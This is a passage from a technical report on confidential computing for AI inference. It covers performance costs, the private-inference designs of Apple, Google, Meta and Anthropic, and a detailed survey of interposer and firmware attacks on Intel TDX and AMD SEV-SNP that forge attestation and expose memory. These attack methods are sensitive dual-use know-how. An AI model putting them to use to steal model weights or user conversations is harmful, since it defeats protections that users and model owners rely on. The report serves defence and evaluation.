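Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and NVIDIA tested its own product, so both sources have a commercial interest in reporting small losses. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, but throughput fell by an average of about 3.9 percent across its 14 tests. The low figures are still plausible, because both sources tested with the improvements that address the measured delays. An operator who switches on confidential mode without these improvements should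 expect a larger loss.

Smaller models can run in a TEE without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on an Intel server processor and lost 5.5 to 10.7 percent of throughput with TDX and 4.8 to 6.2 percent with SGX. Using two processors raised the loss with TDX to between 12 and 24 percent, partly because the hardware encrypts the traffic between them.

### Protecting users and protecting weights

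The same hardware can keep a user's questions secret from the company that runs the service, or keep a company's model weights secret from the data centre that hosts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent aims, and a system can achieve one without the other.

If an AI company runs its model in a confidential virtual machine on a rented cloud server, the cloud provider cannot copy the weights, but the AI company's own software could still save every question users ask. To protect users from the AI company, the service also has to let them, or experts they trust, check that software. A service that runs an openly published model has no secret weights but may still need to protect its users.

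NVIDIA's arrangement for running a secret model on a customer's machines hides the weights from the customer, but does not protect the customer against a malicious virtual machine image from the model's supplier.

### Apple, Google and Meta

Apple, Google and Meta built their services mainly to protect users from the company that runs them. All three use relays operated by other companies to hide users' IP addresses, which makes it harder for an insider to single out one person's requests.

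Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the models on an iPhone. It is meant to keep these requests secret even from Apple's administrators. At launch, it ran on servers built around Apple's own chips instead of using TDX or SEV-SNP, and Apple dedicated each machine to the service. The servers' operating system has no remote login and deletes each request after answering it. The phone encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software appears in a public log.

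Outsiders can inspect more of Apple's system than of most others. Apple publishes the software images listed in the log, a tool for running the software on a Mac and some of the source code. It also offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. In 2024 Apple said it had given outside auditors early access, but it did not publish their findings with the announcement. Researchers cannot examine the servers in Apple's data centres, so they have to trust Apple's account of the hardware.

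Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones and is meant to keep users' data from Google's staff. It uses Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and protects work on ordinary processors with AMD's memory encryption. At launch, outsiders had a technical description and a review by NCC Group, but no equivalent of the software that Apple provides for outsiders to run.

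NCC Group found a timing side channel in the relay system that could identify users under some conditions. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users would obscure the signal. NCC Group also found three flaws in the attestation software that could let an attacker disrupt the service. It concluded that the design strongly limited the exposure of users' data unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it. Google designs the chips, writes the software and runs the data centres, so the design protects users much better against a dishonest employee than against the company itself.

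Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users use AI features such as message summaries. WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so Meta normally cannot read them, and the service is meant to keep them unreadable to Meta while a model processes them. It combines SEV-SNP with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. An outside company keeps a public log of hashes of the approved software, and the phone checks the server's attestation report against this log.

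Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system and reported 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. In one, the virtual machine loaded settings from the untrusted host after taking its measurements. An attacker who controlled the host could have used these settings to run malicious code without changing the attestation report. Meta fixed the most serious problems.

### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

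Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, describes a design rather than a working service. A small program in a trusted execution environment receives the encrypted weights from the model's owner and the encrypted question from the user, runs the model and encrypts the answer. The design is meant to hide both the weights and the conversation from the cloud provider.

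The main decision in protecting the weights is where to keep the decryption key. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient place, but an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account could change the access rules and decrypt the weights. The owner could instead run a key service on its own machines, but this is harder to build securely. RAND's two highest security levels require a key that the TEE creates and never releases. This is difficult on systems whose TEEs have no permanent storage, because the key disappears when the TEE shuts down.

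The design protects users' questions only if they stay encrypted until they reach the TEE. Many services decrypt traffic on a separate machine first, and the operator can read it there. Users also need access to the program's source code to check that it does not save their questions. If only the model's owner and the cloud provider can read the code, users have to trust those two companies.

Reading source code is not enough to know what the compiled program contains, so the paper recommends reproducible builds, in which each party compiles the code separately and compares the result with the published program. This comparison would miss a backdoor inserted by a compiler like Thompson's if everyone used the same compiler.

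The paper does not cover the links between AI chips, which large models need. On a Hopper server with eight GPUs, those links would carry unencrypted data. The paper also says it is not a full security review, and there is no finished system for outsiders to audit.

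## Attacks on the protected hardware

Confidential virtual machines are meant to keep their data secret from whoever runs the server. Between December 2024 and November 2026, researchers repeatedly broke this protection on real server processors. Some attacks need a small circuit beside a memory module, while others need only control of the server's software, which confidential virtual machines are supposed to withstand.

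### Old data that still decrypts

TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory but do not guarantee freshness, which means the processor cannot tell whether the data it reads back is the latest version. Suppose a virtual machine replaces a chatbot's standing instructions with a corrected version. If someone then puts the old encrypted blocks back into the memory chips, the processor decrypts them without an error, and the chatbot keeps using the old instructions.

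A check value stored beside each block would not help, because an attacker could put back the old block together with its old check value. A hash tree solves this by also hashing the hashes. For four blocks of memory, the processor calculates

left = H(block 1 ‖ block 2), right = H(block 3 ‖ block 4), root = H(left ‖ right),

and keeps the root inside the chip. If an attacker restores an old version of block 1, it no longer matches the left hash. If the attacker restores the old left hash too, that no longer matches the root, which the attacker cannot reach.

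The tree takes a lot of space and work to maintain when the memory is large. Processors usually read memory in blocks of 64 bytes, so a terabyte contains about 17 billion blocks. If each hash takes 8 bytes and each node of the tree covers eight blocks or hashes, the tree has 12 levels and takes up a seventh as much space as the data, or about 157 gigabytes. Every write also changes one hash on each level. Intel's first version of SGX had such a tree, but protected only about 128 megabytes, far less than a language model needs. For servers, the makers gave up freshness to protect much larger memories. TechRadar's *Battering down the doors* also describes this trade-off.

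### DDRop

Researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google exploited this gap in September 2026 with an interposer fitted between a memory module and its socket. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the interposer's parts at $159, excluding labour and development. Someone must fit the interposer during one short visit, and the attacker must also control the hypervisor and the mainboard's firmware. After the visit, the attack runs entirely in software.

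When the processor writes to memory, the board can make the module reject the command as faulty and keep the old data. The board also blocks the error signal, so the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

On TDX, the researchers used DDRop against the page tables. When the TDX module sets up a new page table for a virtual machine, it first fills the page with empty entries. If DDRop drops those writes, the page keeps encrypted data that the attacker prepared earlier, which decrypts into entries the attacker chose. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any location in main memory, and this step works every time.

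The researchers first used this access to read a victim's memory. Each virtual machine has a debug flag, normally off, that when switched on lets the hypervisor read the machine's memory through TDX's debugging commands. The attacker's machine can overwrite the victim's flag but does not have the victim's key, so whatever it writes decrypts to random bits. Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of switching the flag on, and four independent attempts have about a 94 percent chance of at least one success. The attacker then copies the victim's memory as plain text and restores the original encrypted data. The victim keeps running, and its attestation report stays the same.

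They also made a malicious virtual machine look trustworthy. The attacker starts a machine with a backdoor and replaces its launch measurement with that of a trusted program. The replacement doesn't depend on chance, because the machine's control data uses its own key and the attacker can write an exact value. The TDX module then signs a report containing the false measurement. An AI company that relied on this report would send its model key to the attacker.

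TDX's default mode, logical integrity, allows both attacks. A stronger optional mode, cryptographic integrity, prevents an attacker from tampering with data encrypted under a different key, which stops the attack on the victim's debug flag. The false-measurement attack still works in this mode, because the attacker only changes data under the malicious machine's own key.

DDRop also works on SEV-SNP, where it can make a protected virtual machine keep using old data. For example, if the hypervisor requests a page move and the interposer drops the copy, the virtual machine may read whatever it had stored earlier at the new location. This breaks the virtual machine's integrity, but De Meulemeester and colleagues describe the debug attack and the forged measurement only for TDX.

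### Earlier attacks on memory modules

Researchers had attacked protected memory with cheap equipment before DDRop. In BadRAM, published in December 2024, they changed a small chip on the memory module that reports the module's capacity to the processor. The chip then reported more memory than the module had, so two addresses led to the same memory cells, and the attacker could use one address to get around the protection on the other. According to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, the equipment cost less than $10 and let the researchers fake attestation reports and put backdoors into any virtual machine protected by SEV.

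Firmware can detect BadRAM by looking for duplicate addresses when the server starts. Battering RAM, published in 2025, gets past this check because its interposer behaves normally during startup and creates the duplicates later. Keysight (2025) reports that the attack gave the researchers read and write access to memory protected by SGX and let them falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. It works only with DDR4, the older type of server memory, because DDR5 sends addresses in a different format.

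WireTap and TEE.fail, also from 2025, only record the memory traffic. They exploit deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. If a block can hold one of 16 values, an attacker who records the encrypted form of each one can later recognise the value without knowing the encryption key. Intel (2025) describes this as building a dictionary. By recognising enough intermediate values while a processor calculates a signature, the attacker can work out the signing key.

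WireTap extracted a signing key from SGX on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5 and to TDX and SEV-SNP. It worked even with ciphertext hiding, an AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, because the interposer reads the traffic directly. In some cases, it extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines, according to the researchers' announcement quoted in The Hacker News (2025). Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacker must also control the kernel, and calls it a three-minute attack.

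| Attack | Cost of parts | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Under $10 | Makes a memory module report a false size | False attestation and backdoors on SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under $50 | Redirects addresses on DDR4 | Access to SGX memory, false attestation on SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | Records DDR4 traffic | SGX signing key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Records DDR5 traffic | Keys from TDX and SEV-SNP |
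| DDRop (2026) | $159 | Drops writes on DDR5 | Access to TDX memory, false attestation on TDX, old data on SEV-SNP |

DDRop is harder to notice than TEE.fail because it runs at full speed, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down to suit second-hand laboratory equipment.

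### What TEE.fail meant for NVIDIA's GPUs

TEE.fail undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs without breaking into a GPU. A customer using a confidential GPU checks one report from the processor and another from the GPU. With a stolen processor key, an attacker can sign a false report about the virtual machine. The GPU's report must be genuine, but it does not identify the virtual machine using the GPU, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. The attacker can therefore use a valid report from a GPU elsewhere.

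The researchers used this method to run GPU programs without protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. A user of a private chatbot would see two valid reports and then send questions to an ordinary server whose administrator could read them. A company that released its model key after checking the reports would likewise expose its weights. Tying each GPU report to one virtual machine would stop attackers from borrowing reports, but a stolen processor key would still let them forge the processor's report.

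### Breaking SEV-SNP with software alone

In 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich published Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior, four attacks on SEV-SNP that need no physical access. All target the Infinity Fabric, the network inside AMD's processors that connects the cores, the memory controllers and the security processor. SEV-SNP relies on the security processor to set up the reverse map table, which records who owns each memory page.

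*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains the weakness these attacks share. AMD's threat model treats the mainboard's firmware and the hypervisor as untrusted, but both can change how the interconnect, the chip's internal network, handles data. The security processor can therefore write the correct value and have it end up in the wrong place.

During startup, Fabricked misroutes the writes that should set up the reverse map table, so the table is never set up properly. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a malicious host then gets full read and write access to protected memory and can forge attestation reports.

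*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) uses the security processor's privileges to attack confidential virtual machines. AMD's chips rank the components on their internal network from 0, the most trusted, to 7. The security processor has level 0 and the hypervisor level 7, so the network blocks some of the hypervisor's attempts to change internal settings. The attack got around this by making an internal control unit share an address with ordinary memory. The hypervisor then had the security processor copy data to that address, which changed the unit's settings instead of the memory. This was used to switch off the IOMMU's protection for confidential virtual machines, so that devices under the hypervisor's control could read and write the virtual machines' memory. The attack took between 1 and 25 milliseconds and worked every time.

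Processors keep recently changed data in on-chip caches and copy it to main memory later. In *Staleus*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found a setting that makes the security processor bypass these caches. The security processor then works with outdated data, and newer data from the caches can overwrite what it writes. A hypervisor can use this to forge a virtual machine's control data and switch on debug mode.

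Schlüter and Shinde disagree with AMD about how hard the attack is. They report a success rate of 100 percent. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says that the attack depends on precise timing, and rates its severity at only 4.0 out of 10. AMD scored the attack as damaging integrity but not confidentiality, although the researchers could also read the virtual machine's memory.

Mior is the newest of the four attacks. The security processor writes a table during startup and appears to read it back to check that it is correct. The researchers redirected these reads and writes to the memory of a graphics card they controlled. The card returned the expected values, so startup finished without errors while part of the real table remained uninitialised. They could then enable debugging on a protected virtual machine and read and change its memory, which worked in all 1,000 attempts, according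 to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). In another test, they gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. Most AI servers already contain the kind of device Mior needs.

| Attack | Access needed | Result | Generations affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and mainboard firmware | Reads and changes memory, forges reports | Zen 5, with fixes also for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | November and December 2025 |
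| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Reads and changes memory, forges reports | Zen 4 and Zen 5, with a fix for one of its two flaws on Zen 3 | November and December 2025 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Reads and changes memory | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | November and December 2025 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, mainboard firmware and a PCIe device | Reads and changes memory, forges reports | Zen 5, possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Security firmware in August 2026, mainboard firmware planned for December |

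These dates are for AMD's main server processors. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) tells customers to get the updates from their server's manufacturer, so they may have to wait longer. AMD had released its fixes for the first three attacks months before the details became public. Mior was published in November, before the planned mainboard update. The fix for Fabricked did not stop Mior, which exploits a separate flaw.

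Skyfall, published alongside Mior, reads data that the processor leaves in its cache when a virtual machine fails to start. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google used it to recover a disk-encryption key, but they had altered the victim's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. The same method could expose the key to a model's weights. In January 2026, researchers at the German institute CISPA published StackWarp, another software attack on SEV-SNP. They used it to reconstruct a private key and take control of a virtual machine's kernel.

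In its marketing, Intel (2026) says that from 2023 to 2025 AMD reported 77 percent more flaws in its confidential-computing firmware than Intel did. Such a count depends on how closely people look for flaws and how each company reports them, so it is weak evidence about which product is safer. Staleus does not apply to TDX, which has no comparable security processor, but DDRop achieved more on TDX than on SEV-SNP.

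### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD issued fixes for the software attacks, but it says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it will not fix TEE.fail because the threat model for SEV-SNP excludes physical attacks. It gave the same answer about Battering RAM. Intel also considers Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail out of scope.

The makers have good reasons for excluding interposer attacks, and they published the exclusion in advance. Someone has to reach the server to install an interposer, which guards and locked racks can prevent. A hash tree for a terabyte of memory would add overhead for every customer, including the many who mainly fear a hacked hypervisor.

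De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which controls physical access to the servers. They note that an attacker could also get access through a dishonest technician, by tampering with a server in transit, or through a government order. In its 2026 report, Intel promises "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads", which a customer could easily take to include such cases.

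The design of the products also weakens the makers' argument. Wilke explains in a doctoral thesis on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP that access restrictions keep other software out, while memory encryption is there to prevent physical attacks. It would be odd to encrypt the memory but treat every physical attack on it as out of scope. The makers could reply that encryption still defeats simpler thefts, such as removing a memory module and reading it elsewhere.

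AMD has not always kept to its exclusion of physical attacks. In August 2026 it disclosed one that could let an attacker run code on the security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) calls the attack out of scope but lists updates against it as an extra precaution. Whether AMD fixes a flaw probably depends as much on how difficult the repair is as on the threat model, since a firmware update can fix this flaw but cannot add freshness to memory encryption.

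The exclusion is reasonable for a company that trusts its cloud provider's buildings and staff, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise that even the provider cannot read the data.

### What other protections would add

A data-centre operator can make it harder to fit an interposer by locking the racks, filming them and requiring two people for every repair. These measures help against a thief or a single dishonest technician, but not against the provider's management or a government that can order the provider to cooperate. They also don't protect against attacks that use servers elsewhere. An attacker can buy a server with a genuine processor, extract its attestation key at home and impersonate machines in a guarded building until the processor's maker revokes the key.

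A location check would address that attack by comparing each report with a reliable list of the chips in the guarded building, but it would not detect an interposer in a server on the list.

Tamper detection could cover this case. A sensor could erase the server's keys when someone opens the chassis, and staff could inspect the memory sockets before the server is used again. But technicians also open servers for ordinary repairs, and a provider that wanted to cheat could disable the sensor or ignore its alarm, so the customer would need a signed record from hardware that the provider cannot alter. Startup checks of the memory's behaviour are not enough, because Battering RAM passes them.

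New hardware could remove these weaknesses. Processor makers could use a hash tree to protect only the page tables and control data. If these took up 1 percent of a terabyte, the tree would need about 1.6 gigabytes, instead of the 157 needed to cover the whole terabyte. The smaller tree would stop the attacks that DDRop demonstrated on TDX, though an attacker could still make a virtual machine use old versions of its ordinary data. If the encryption used a number that changed with every write, the dictionaries in WireTap and TEE.fail would no longer work, but the processor would have to store those numbers too. Memory in the same package as the processor, like the HBM in large GPUs, has no socket for an interposer, but its capacity is limited.

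The software attacks need a different fix. Giersfeld and colleagues attribute BreakFAST partly to the security processor using its full privileges even for requests that do not need them. A future design could lower those privileges when the processor acts for the hypervisor. AMD could also lock more of the internal network's settings before any untrusted software runs. According to *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, these settings are spread over dozens of components and are too complex to test exhaustively, so more flaws of this type are likely.

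### What a break means for an AI service

A service that relies on these chips can respond fairly well to a software flaw, because AMD's security notices list the minimum firmware versions that should appear in an attestation report, and a customer's verifier can refuse any server that has not installed the fix. Services such as Meta's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute rely on AMD's memory encryption. Before the fixes, an insider who controlled the host might have been able to read users' messages on an affected processor while the attestation reports looked normal. Updating the firmware protects later conversations but does not show whether anyone read the earlier ones.

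No firmware version stops TEE.fail or DDRop. Until new hardware arrives, an AI company has to decide which buildings and people it trusts, and release its model keys only to servers in those buildings. This matters most for secret weights, because a single forged report is enough to lose them permanently. A company can limit the damage by keeping its most valuable models in its own data centres and running only smaller ones on rented servers.

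To read users' conversations, an attacker would have to keep control of the server or keep passing off an unprotected server as a protected one. The company that runs the service can do both more easily than an outsider, so users are still exposed to it.

All of these attacks were laboratory demonstrations. SecurityWeek thought StackWarp was unlikely to be used in practice, because the attacker would normally have to be a rogue employee or a skilled intruder with control of the host. DDRop demands even more of an attacker, but its researchers have published the circuit designs and firmware, so someone who can reach a server no longer has to develop the equipment.
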